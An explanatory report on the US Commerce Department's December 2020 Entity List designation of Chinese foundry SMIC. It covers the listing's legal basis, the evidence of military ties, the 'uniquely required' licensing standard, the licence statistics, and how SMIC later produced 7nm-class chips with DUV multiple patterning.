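# The US Entity List designation of SMIC, December 2020

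## What is the Entity List, and why was SMIC put on it?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), of Shanghai, is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC and ten related companies on its Entity List, and from that day anyone sending them goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction needed a licence. The department cited links between SMIC and China's military industry, which SMIC denies having. The listing came a month before Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as president, and later administrations have kept it.

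The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, keeps the Entity List. BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items "subject to the EAR" are those the regulations cover, which include anything of American origin and some things made abroad.

### Foundries, nodes and tools

Many companies whose names appear on chips, such as Qualcomm and Huawei, own no chip factory, or fab. They design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the market leader among foundries. SMIC is also a foundry, founded in 2000 by a veteran of American and Taiwanese chip companies. It had revenue of $3.1 billion in 2019, nearly 60% of it from Chinese companies and about a fifth from Huawei alone, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Weighs Export Controls on China's Top Chip Maker* (2020).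 The Chinese state's stake in SMIC had grown to more than 45% by 2018, according to an OECD figure cited in Whalen's *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer* (2020).

A foundry's rank depends mostly on its most advanced node. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre, such as 28nm, 14nm, 10nm or 7nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, which let a chip of the same area run faster or use less power, but the number isn't the size of any actual part of the chip. In 2020 SMIC offered processes from 350nm, which was decades old, down to 14nm, which it had only just begun producing that July (Shilov, 2020, *SMIC*, EE Times). TSMC and Samsung had already gone through the 10nm and 7nm generations and were making chips at 5nm.

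A foundry's ability to move to the next node depends largely on its machinery. The critical step is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography prints with 193nm light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5nm light, which prints much finer lines in one exposure, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. SMIC owned DUV machines from ASML and had also bought an EUV machine, but Shilov reported that export requirements had kept the company from obtaining it in 2019. The biggest gap in SMIC's equipment therefore existed a year before the company was put on the Entity List.

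Lithography is one of many kinds of steps in chipmaking. Other machines lay down thin films of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result, and American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in these areas. US firms held 45% of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2020, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that as much as half of SMIC's equipment was American. The Congressional Research Service noted in *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021) that US sales of chipmaking equipment, tools and software to China had tripled since 2014. This dependence on American technology made an export control on SMIC worth considering. "The U.S. still has the stranglehold on the technology that they need," Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told The Wall Street Journal.

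### How the Entity List works

A listing creates a licence requirement rather than banning trade with a company, and how much it hurts depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case for the sale. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the BIS rule that listed SMIC, covered 77 parties and set a presumption of denial on all items for sixty of them. For the eleven companies in the SMIC group, it set a presumption of denial on items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and case-by-case review for the rest.

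The legal test for listing is loose. BIS may list a party where there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) first wrote this ground for listing into the regulations, it specified that the activities need not involve anything subject to the EAR. So the government did not have to show that SMIC had broken an export rule or that any American machine had been diverted. Officials must be able to state the facts behind a listing, but the test does not require BIS to publish them.

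Earlier listings had mostly punished violations of export rules. By 2020, as The Wall Street Journal observed, officials were increasingly justifying them on broader grounds of national security. An early example came in 2018, when BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, partly because its planned output threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supplied the US military, a concern about market share as much as weapons.

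The End-User Review Committee decides which parties to list. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can block a removal but not a listing. Removals still happen, and the rule that added SMIC also removed Ben Gurion University in Israel, which had been on the list since February 1997. But the unanimity requirement matters when an outgoing administration lists a party in its last weeks, because its successor needs every department to agree before it can undo the decision.

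### August to December 2020

For years BIS had treated SMIC as a fairly safe customer. Until 2016 the company held "validated end-user" status, which lets approved foreign buyers receive certain controlled items without a separate licence for each shipment. SMIC also says it hosted several visits from US officials. Even in early 2020, when some suppliers asked Commerce for licences to sell to SMIC as a possible military end user, Commerce told them they did not need any, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (*U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*, Fox Business).

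In August 2020 SOS International, a defence contractor in Virginia, produced a report on SMIC's ties to China's defence sector. The company funded the research itself.

One concerned CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics. According to Whalen, the analysts wrote that SMIC had helped CETC test new manufacturing technologies and had used CETC technologies in its own production. In *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020), Roslyn Layton, co-founder of the advocacy group China Tech Threat, went further and called a CETC subsidiary a key customer of SMIC. The difference matters because a company whose production equipment SMIC tries out is closer to a supplier than to a buyer of chips, so the relationship tells us less about where SMIC's chips end up.

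The other kind of evidence came from papers by scientists at universities linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, about chips they had designed for SMIC's processes. Some of the scientists worked at a military academy that Commerce had blacklisted in 2015 over supercomputers allegedly used to simulate nuclear tests. Layton adds that some of the research dealt with radiation hardening, which protects chips in space and in military use, and that it used a SMIC process design kit, the files a foundry gives designers so their circuits suit its production line. SOS International's analysts concluded that the scientists had fitted their research so closely to SMIC's specifications that it was "impossible for them to manufacture their chips at another foundry".

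This evidence is not very direct. A paper of this sort is good evidence that a military researcher had SMIC's design files, and perhaps finished chips, but weak evidence that SMIC knew who the end user was, and weaker still that the chips went into a weapon. "Impossible" also seems too strong, since engineers can rework a design for another foundry, though doing so is expensive. The Wall Street Journal, which gave the fullest account of the report, noted that it did not allege direct sales to the Chinese military or estimate the military share of SMIC's revenue. Triolo, who had read the report, called the links tenuous. James Mulvenon of SOS International stood by the findings and described SMIC as "deeply embedded in defense-industrial military research projects".

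The report circulated among several agencies, including BIS. In early September the Pentagon proposed that the End-User Review Committee list SMIC, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs blacklisting China's chipmaker SMIC*, carried in The Tribune). It was unclear whether the other departments agreed. On 4 September a Defense Department spokeswoman confirmed that a listing was under study, and the next day she said it would ensure that "all exports to SMIC would undergo a more comprehensive review". She would not discuss the reasons. SMIC's shares fell 23% in a day.

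The next step was smaller. In a letter to suppliers dated 25 September, BIS wrote that exports to SMIC and its subsidiaries posed "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use", and that certain items now needed a licence. The letter relied on an existing rule that requires exporters to have a licence to send specified items to China when they know the items are going to a military user or a military use. Until then, suppliers had to judge for themselves whether SMIC fell under that rule, and those who asked had been told that it did not. BIS had now given the opposite answer within the same year. It declined to comment on SMIC specifically and did not publicly explain why it had changed its mind.

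The letter also restricted less than a listing would have. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce official, told Bloomberg that the military end-use rules cover only a subset of American items, while the Entity List covers all of them and some foreign ones (published by Caixin Global as *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker*, 2020). One person familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg that the letter was a compromise between the Defense Department on one side and Commerce and the administration's moderates on the other. That account fits the timing, since the Pentagon asked for a listing at the start of the month and got something milder at the end, but it rests on a single unnamed source. Layton, who wanted SMIC listed outright, reported that some saw the letter as a face-saving device that left SMIC "a way out" if it could prove it had no military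 ties.

On 3 December the Defense Department added SMIC to its own list of "Communist Chinese military companies", along with the oil company CNOOC, a construction technology firm and an engineering consultancy. Congress had ordered this list in a 1999 law aimed at companies "owned or controlled" by the PLA, but the department compiled it only in 2020, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *United States adds China's SMIC and CNOOC to Defense blacklist*. An executive order of November 2020 barred Americans from buying the listed companies' securities. This restricted investment in SMIC but did not stop it from getting machines or spare parts. Anyone tracing the effects of the Entity List therefore has to separate the two measures, although they came two weeks apart and both concern SMIC's supposed military character.

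The Entity List designation followed on 18 December. The published rule does not include the departments' vote tally or explain why September's compromise ended.

### The grounds and the evidence

BIS said it listed SMIC because of China's doctrine of military-civil fusion and "evidence of activities between SMIC and entities of concern" in the country's military industry. Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese government joins civilian and military development so that technology acquired by a commercial company can also serve the armed forces. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, emphasised this policy in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement on the listing. He said SMIC "perfectly illustrates the risks of China's leverage of U.S. technology" for military modernisation. He added that the restrictions would keep China from using American technology, through SMIC, its "national champion",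 to develop advanced technology of its own.

Ross's second point is about capability, and would hold even if SMIC had never made a chip for the military. If the Chinese state can call on any company's technology, then the better SMIC gets, the better supplied the PLA will be, whatever SMIC's managers intend. But this applies to every competent chipmaker in China. Layton had urged Commerce to list two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, on much the same reasoning, and neither was in the December rule. To explain why SMIC in particular belonged on the list, the government needed the evidence of SMIC's activities that it cited but did not publish.

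Other entries in the same rule are more specific. BIS tied a Chinese construction company to land reclamation at Mischief Reef in the South China Sea. It accused Tianjin University and several individuals of more than a dozen thefts of trade secrets, and cited a 2015 indictment. It named the front company through which two Russian firms had allegedly bought radiation-hardened parts. For SMIC, BIS named no partner, contract, product or date. The government may well have held classified or commercially confidential material that it could not publish, but outsiders who want to check the case have only the SOS International report and a few facts about ownership. One is that Datang Telecom, which supplies technology to the PLA, held a large stake in SMIC and a seat on its board. In *The U.S. just undercut China's best shot at semiconductor independence* (Barrett, 2020), the analyst Richard Windsor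 called this "a fairly strong link to the military".

In *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media* (2020), issued on 5 September, SMIC said that it served "solely" civilian and commercial users and uses, that it had no relationship with the Chinese military, and that any suggestion otherwise was false. It repeated this after the September letter, adding that it did not manufacture for military end users.

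Evidence published after the listing makes the broadest version of that denial hard to accept. Reuters later found, in an investigation republished by Sawt Beirut International, that the chip-design firm Brite Semiconductor had provided design services to at least six Chinese military suppliers. SMIC is Brite's second-largest shareholder and top supplier. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) reported that SMIC products were being used in Chinese military research by 2004 at the latest. Brite's case suggests that both sides could be describing the same business, since a foundry that sells only to commercial design firms can truthfully report no military customers even if some of those firms work for the military. Such indirect ties are probably enough to meet a legal test that requires only a "significant risk". They fall well short of showing that the PLA owned or controlled SMIC,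 which was the standard in the 1999 law behind the Pentagon's list.

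## What did the listing forbid, and what could suppliers still sell?

The December 2020 rule placed a broad licence requirement on SMIC. For SMIC, the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the licence exceptions that let exporters send some goods without applying. Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020) pointed out that the requirement covered even "EAR99" items. EAR99 is the regulations' residual class for ordinary commercial goods, which normally need no licence for China. Suppliers also had to apply when SMIC was only the purchaser or a middleman. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, this held "whether or not the listed party actually takes possession of the items".

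The listing covered a wide range of items, but most of them faced only case-by-case review. For SMIC, BIS applied a presumption of denial only to the "uniquely required" items, a class it described as "including extreme ultraviolet technology". Sixty other parties, including two dozen shipbuilding research institutes, faced that presumption for every item. The drone maker DJI, which was not among the sixty, was exempt from the presumption only for goods needed against infectious disease.

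### "Uniquely required"

An etching machine that works on both 28nm and 7nm chips is not "uniquely" required for either node, even though a fab cannot make 7nm chips without etching. Its maker could therefore apply to sell it to SMIC under case-by-case review. The same goes for a DUV lithography machine. SMIC ran many older production lines, and a supplier could truthfully name one of them as the destination.

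The EAR did not define "uniquely required". In *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), the law firm Orrick tried to derive a meaning from the regulations' existing definition of "required" technology, which covers technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. Orrick gives the example of a car that can do 300 miles an hour. The car needs tyres and fuel, but only the engine is peculiarly responsible for the speed, and the engine still counts if it can also run slower. Orrick argued that adding "uniquely" narrows the class to an engine that runs only at 300 miles an hour, because any looser reading would make the word redundant.

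Officials did not settle how the rule applied to machines that work both above and below 10nm. On the day of the listing, a senior Commerce official told reporters that BIS would review shipments for nodes above 10nm case by case, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). That description divides the trade by node, but the rule divides it by item, so the treatment of these machines remained unclear. Orrick reported that a senior BIS official later told industry that such a machine would escape the presumption of denial, and on another occasion said the opposite. Suppliers also could not be sure that the other departments reviewing their applications would accept the narrow reading, and those departments could refuse an application even under case-by-case review.

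Three days after the listing, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio, both Republicans, told Commerce that the rule would be "utterly ineffective". In their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020), they cited public remarks by TSMC that a chipmaker can reuse nearly 95% of its tools from older generations in production below 10nm. They wanted BIS to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" and to raise the threshold to 16nm. Handel Jones, who runs a chip consultancy, similarly said that some tools for making 14nm chips can also make 7nm ones (Taiwan News, citing The Wall Street Journal).

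The 95% figure came from TSMC's experience, not from a survey of SMIC's fabs, and it doesn't prove the case on its own. BIS officials said they meant to catch a very limited set of chokepoint technologies, and a control on one tool in twenty can stop a production line if that tool has no substitute. The narrow wording therefore relied on SMIC being unable to get below 10nm without the few items it covered. SMIC later made 7nm-class chips with DUV machines, so the approach failed, at least for that node.

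There was a respectable argument for keeping the restrictions narrow. In *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a defence of its licensing record, the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that when a buyer can get a comparable product from another country, a restriction imposed only by the United States may achieve little and lose American firms the sale. This is a good reason to let SMIC buy ordinary parts and machines that have foreign rivals, but a much weaker reason to let it buy equipment in which American companies led the market. The wording of the rule did not distinguish between the two.

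### The EUV machine and other foreign tools

EUV was the only technology that BIS named in the strict part of the rule, and SMIC already could not get it. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others identified as SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The regulations at the time let Washington require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from a third country if American components made up more than 25% of their value. Commerce audited the machine, and one of Reuters' sources said the machine's American content fell below the threshold.

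That left the United States to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to do so, and Rutte received an American intelligence report on the sale's possible consequences when he visited the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML disputed that American pressure had caused the delay. Its spokeswoman told the South China Morning Post that a renewal request was pending and that until the Dutch authorities decided, "we cannot ship EUVs to China" (*Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*). ASML still had no permission in February 2022, according to Euronews (2022). In June 2026 the company told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

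It was therefore the Dutch refusal, about eighteen months before the listing, that kept EUV out of SMIC's fabs. If the audit's finding still held in December 2020, a complete machine sent from the Netherlands may not have been subject to the EAR, and the presumption of denial would then not have applied to it. The presumption probably served as insurance, since it covered American-made EUV parts, software and know-how and would have made a machine harder to install and maintain if the Dutch government had later approved an export.

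ASML continued to supply SMIC with DUV machines, an older type of lithography equipment, from the Netherlands. ASML's finance chief said that, as the company broadly understood the rules, it could ship DUV systems from the Netherlands to Chinese customers, including SMIC, without an export licence. Only parts or systems sent directly from the United States would need one (CnTechPost's *SMIC said to have access to almost all types of ASML lithography* (2021)). On 1 February 2021, six weeks after the listing, ASML and SMIC extended their purchase agreement for DUV machines to the end of that year. ASML's *Clarification on SMIC volume purchasing agreement* (2021) puts SMIC's orders under the agreement at $1.2 billion between March 2020 and early March 2021, but does not separate orders placed before the listing from those placed after it.

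BIS could have reached such machines with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. It had applied one to Huawei in August 2020. McCaul and Rubio asked for the same for SMIC in their December letter, and a further letter to Commerce, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) in March, contained the same request. Without such a rule, a foreign toolmaker with little American content in its machines could sell to SMIC much as before, while an American competitor had to apply for a license and wait for a decision.

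### SMIC's own forecast

On 20 December 2020, SMIC told the Hong Kong stock exchange that, by its preliminary assessment, the listing would have "no material adverse effect" on its short-term operations and finances, but would have a "material adverse effect" on research and new capacity at 10nm and below (SMIC's *Announcement in Relation to Inclusion in the Entity List*). The next day, McCaul and Rubio quoted only the first part of this assessment as proof that the rule was ineffective.

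This forecast deserves more weight than SMIC's statements to the press about its military ties, because a publicly traded company can get into serious trouble for misleading its shareholders. It also follows the rule closely, since SMIC expected little harm where BIS would review license applications case by case and real harm where BIS would presume denial. Still, SMIC was writing two days after the listing and could not know how officials would handle applications. In February 2021 its finance chief, Gao Yonggang, was still warning of "risks and uncertainties" in the year's forecasts because of limits on its American purchases (Yicai Global's *SMIC Shares Sink as Chipmaker Says Question Mark Hangs Over Earnings Outlook* (2021)).

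SMIC shifted its spending plans towards what the rule allowed. It budgeted $4.3 billion of capital expenditure for 2021, most of it for processes that do not use FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used in its 14nm chips. It also said that, because of the listing, it would consider putting more effort into its first two generations of FinFET process.

### The licensing record

The best evidence of how BIS applied the rule is its figures on applications to sell to SMIC and Huawei between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them in October 2021, at McCaul's request. *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* (2021), by the law firm Foley Hoag, lists the full counts.

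| Decision | SMIC: applications | SMIC: value | Huawei: applications | Huawei: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 188 | $41.9 billion | 113 | $61.4 billion |
| Returned without action | 17 | $1.2 billion | 48 | $29.8 billion |
| Denied | 1 | $57,408,000 | 2 | $57,408,002 |

BIS approved 91.3% of the 206 applications involving SMIC and denied one. That rate is consistent with SMIC's licensing policy, which was case-by-case review for most items. Foley Hoag mistakenly took the policy to be a presumption of denial and concluded that the reality was "just the opposite". It also misdated the listing to 2019. *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (McCaul, 2024) later described the same record as BIS approving "$40 billion worth of exports to SMIC" in six months while denying fewer than 1% of licences. The percentage is right, but the $40 billion figure does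 not measure exports.

The data window opens 39 days before the listing, probably because McCaul's committee requested the data on 9 November. At that point, suppliers needed licences for SMIC only under the narrower September letter. *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (McCaul, 2023) records that BIS answered in May 2021 with figures for only SMIC and Huawei, although the request covered every Chinese company on the list. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes a BIS statement that complained of "an arbitrary snapshot in time". The complaint is fair, though about three-quarters of the window falls after the listing.

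Suppliers also chose what to apply for. They could read the policy first, and they generally submitted applications that were likely to succeed, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) noted of similar data. A company that wanted to sell SMIC something for EUV would probably not have applied. The denial rate therefore does not measure how much trade the strict part of the rule deterred. Huawei offers a rough comparison, because its suppliers had the same choice during the same months. BIS approved only about two-thirds of their applications and returned 28% without action, against 8% for SMIC. A return can mean that the paperwork was deficient or, as Foley Hoag suggested, that the applicant withdrew after meeting opposition. The gap suggests that officials treated SMIC more leniently, although the two companies bought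 different things.

Of the 188 approvals, 121 were for EAR99 items and 28 were for items that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Neither class typically needs a licence for China, and BIS cited the low technical level of such goods in its defence. But an item's class shows whether regulators had singled it out for control, and is a poor guide to its usefulness to a chipmaker. An ordinary spare part can keep an advanced production line running. The published figures do not name the products, so nobody outside government can tell how many of the 149 approvals helped SMIC's advanced lines.

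Not all the goods went to SMIC. BIS said that nearly half of the items in those two classes were semiconductors, and that in many cases the end user was neither Huawei nor SMIC. It did not give a separate share for each company. A foundry's customers own the designs and take the finished chips, and a supplier needed a licence even if SMIC was not the end user. SMIC's only denial may also have had more to do with Huawei. It was worth $57,408,000, and Huawei's two denials came to $57,408,002, so one application probably named both companies and BIS counted it twice.

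The $41.9 billion is the least reliable figure as a measure of trade. A BIS licence generally runs for four years, and its value is the exporter's estimate of what it might ship in that time. BIS added that exporters leave a substantial number of licences partly unused. SMIC's accounts show that deliveries were far below the total. Its capital spending was $5.7 billion in 2020, according to SMM's *SMIC's fourth quarter profit increased by 202.1%*, and $4.5 billion in 2021, according to Pan's *US-China tech war* (2022). Even four years at the higher rate would come to less than $23 billion, and that would have to pay for buildings and for machines from every country. The comparison is rough because capital spending leaves out chemicals, wafers and chips that only passed through SMIC. But SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was $3.9 billion, and it could not have bought anywhere near $41.9 billion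 of American goods in five months.

Even after these deductions, the record supports a modest version of the critics' case. When suppliers asked to sell SMIC something outside the narrow class of "uniquely required" items, officials from four departments nearly always agreed. BIS attached conditions to some licences, but the totals do not show these conditions or how well SMIC kept to them.

Later figures add little about SMIC because they are not broken down by company. In early 2023 McCaul announced that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List between 3 January and 31 March 2022 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*). There were 192 approvals, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*, and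 BIS denied 8% of applications. BIS's 2024 review, which covers 2018 to 2023, lists 2,641 approvals worth about $335 billion and 1,293 applications worth $545 billion that BIS denied, revoked or returned.

In that review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed many of the approvals to the policies set for Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, which it contrasted with the presumption of denial that most listed parties face. McCaul did not really dispute this, but replied in 2023 that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had the authority to update the policies and "start denying licenses" (House Foreign Affairs Committee). He was right that officials could refuse more applications at any time under case-by-case review, but Commerce could not rewrite SMIC's entry on the list without the other departments' agreement.

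## How did SMIC make 7nm chips, and what did the restrictions cost it?

SMIC made 7nm-class chips with DUV immersion machines by building the finest layers in several passes instead of one. TSMC had done this before. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies N7+, a later version of TSMC's 7nm process, as the first that used EUV, so the original version was made without it. The listing did little to block this method, since immersion machines fell outside the "uniquely required" class. SMIC had to use the method, which is expensive, because it lacked an EUV machine.

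### Multiple patterning

The finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follow from a formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It cannot exceed 1 in air, and the film of water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers can lower it, but not below 0.25 for parallel lines in a single exposure. With 193nm light and a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40nm, which means a pitch of 80nm.

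The densest layers of a 7nm-class chip need lines about 40nm apart or closer, measured center to center. Self-aligned double patterning produces them by printing lines 80nm apart and doubling their number. The fab coats the printed lines with a thin film, etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every printed line, spaced 40nm apart, which serve as a stencil for etching the layer below. Repeating the coating and etching doubles the number of lines again, which is called quadruple patterning. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into separate wires.

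Ahmad and Wagner cut through a chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and the pitches they measured fit the formula well.

| Layer in N+3 | Pitch | Method the pitch implies |
|---|---|---|
| Metal 4 to 6 (upper wiring) | 80–82nm | One exposure |
| Metal 2 | 40nm | Double patterning |
| Metal 1 | 38nm | Double patterning |
| Metal 0 (lowest wiring) | 32.5nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Transistor fins | about 32nm | Quadruple patterning |

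The 38nm layer requires a first print at 76nm, with a k1 of about 0.27, so SMIC has very little room left to shrink features with double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner expect metal 2 to shrink to about 35nm in a possible N+4 process, and it would then need quadruple patterning too.

If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a lithography machine can process only a third as many wafers at that layer, so the fab must buy more machines or make fewer chips. The later exposures also have to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and a misplaced cut can break a wire or join two that should be separate. Small losses at each step compound, so if thirty extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, the fab would lose about a quarter of them.

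*Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that SMIC might use a DUV machine three to four times "on a single chip". This figure makes sense only for a single fine layer, since a chip has dozens of layers. CSIS adds that yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could be as low as 15%, and that using the machines more heavily raises energy and maintenance costs.

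Multiple patterning also moves much of the work from lithography to film deposition and etching, where American companies are strong. Working around the missing Dutch machine therefore increased SMIC's need for American machines, which did require a licence under the listing.

EUV avoids most of the extra steps because its wavelength is 13.5nm. With an aperture of 0.33 and a comfortable k1 of 0.4, the half-pitch is about 16nm and the pitch about 33nm, so one exposure can do roughly what requires quadruple patterning on SMIC's tightest layer. EUV machines are slower and more expensive than DUV machines, so TSMC could reasonably start 7nm production without them. Below 7nm, DUV compares steadily less well with EUV.

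### What the teardowns found

The first physical evidence came in July 2022 from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart. Its report, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, said that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" in a chip for mining cryptocurrency. The firm wrote only that the chip "may be leading to" a true 7nm process with scaled logic and memory cells. A mining chip repeats one simple calculation and needs little memory, so it is much easier to make than a phone processor.

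Some specialists doubted the 7nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that SMIC's transistor fins were further apart than those in TSMC's 10nm process, and that two other key pitches were the same as TSMC's at 10nm. TechInsights then compared the chip with TSMC's 7nm process, found many similarities and stood by its conclusion. Node names don't correspond to any measurement on the chip, so there is no strict test of the label, but "7nm-class" is a fair description of a process whose feature spacing is near the wide end for that generation.

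The headline of that TechInsights follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is overstated. SMIC had a fab full of Western equipment, including immersion machines from ASML. Jason Abt of TechInsights explained that a teardown shows structures, materials and dimensions, but there is "no way to specifically identify" the tools that made them (Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*). He also expected SMIC's 7nm capacity to be very limited.

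In September 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone, whose processor, the Kirin 9000S, was harder to make than the mining chip. TechInsights measured its die, or single piece of silicon, at 107mm². Its features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than 5nm, and the spacing of its gates, fins and lower wiring put it at 7nm. TechInsights identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second 7nm generation. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes it as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry. It also says the process supports a full system-on-chip, which answered the main doubt about the mining chip. Analysts could not tell from a single phone how many good chips SMIC got from each wafer or what they cost.

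The latest step is the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made it on N+3, "a scaled evolution" of its 7nm-class technology, and that N+3 remained well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. They could tell double from quadruple patterning in the cross-sections, but not which wavelength of light had printed a layer. The conclusion that SMIC did all this without EUV therefore rests partly on ASML's statement that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

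Despite its density, the Kirin is much less efficient than Apple's chip. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Phone buyers get the full difference, but it overstates what SMIC lost by using DUV on comparable layers, because part of it comes from Huawei's design and Apple also uses a much newer TSMC process.

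### When SMIC bought the machines

No public record links particular machines to N+1, SMIC's first process beyond 14nm, but the timing means SMIC almost certainly had the core tools for it before the December 2020 listing. According to the technology site Appuals, SMIC announced the process early in 2020, and later that year it and the design firm Innosilicon said they had taped out a chip on it, meaning the finished design had gone to the fab. Appuals also reports that TechInsights dated shipments of the mining chip to July 2021, seven months after the listing. Peter Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected the chip because they had long known of the tape-outs.

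SMIC got machines for larger volumes later, by several routes. Its agreement with ASML for DUV machines ran through 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a conversation between chip analysts in September 2023, one speaker complained that "licenses are handed out like candy" and that other fabs were passing tools on to SMIC. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a similar account from CSIS's industry sources. The sources said two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14nm, then legally bought the kinds of etching, deposition and inspection tools SMIC needed.

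SMIC also stockpiled equipment. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe Chinese buyers rushing to place orders in the months between an American rule and any matching Dutch or Japanese one. They add that ASML's NXT:1980 immersion machines, which can make 7nm-class chips, could still go to some SMIC sites in 2025. But stockpiled equipment ages, and in 2024 Asia Financial, citing the market researcher TrendForce, reported that frequent equipment failures were slowing SMIC's production of AI chips.

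### Capacity and yield in 2026

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. CSIS's sources gave a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, gives fewer than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, with an aim of 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because some count machines installed and others count wafers produced. Even 60,000 wafers a month would be only about an eighth of SMIC's total capacity by wafer area.

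The most quoted yield figure is 20%, for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TrendForce reported it in 2024, and a source gave CSIS the same number, which SemiWiki quotes as roughly 16 fully working dies out of 80 on a wafer. SMIC may be able to sell a larger share, since dies with minor faults can still have some use. Tom's Hardware gives the same rate for chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. These reports may come from the same few people, and SMIC's yield has probably improved since the earliest of them.

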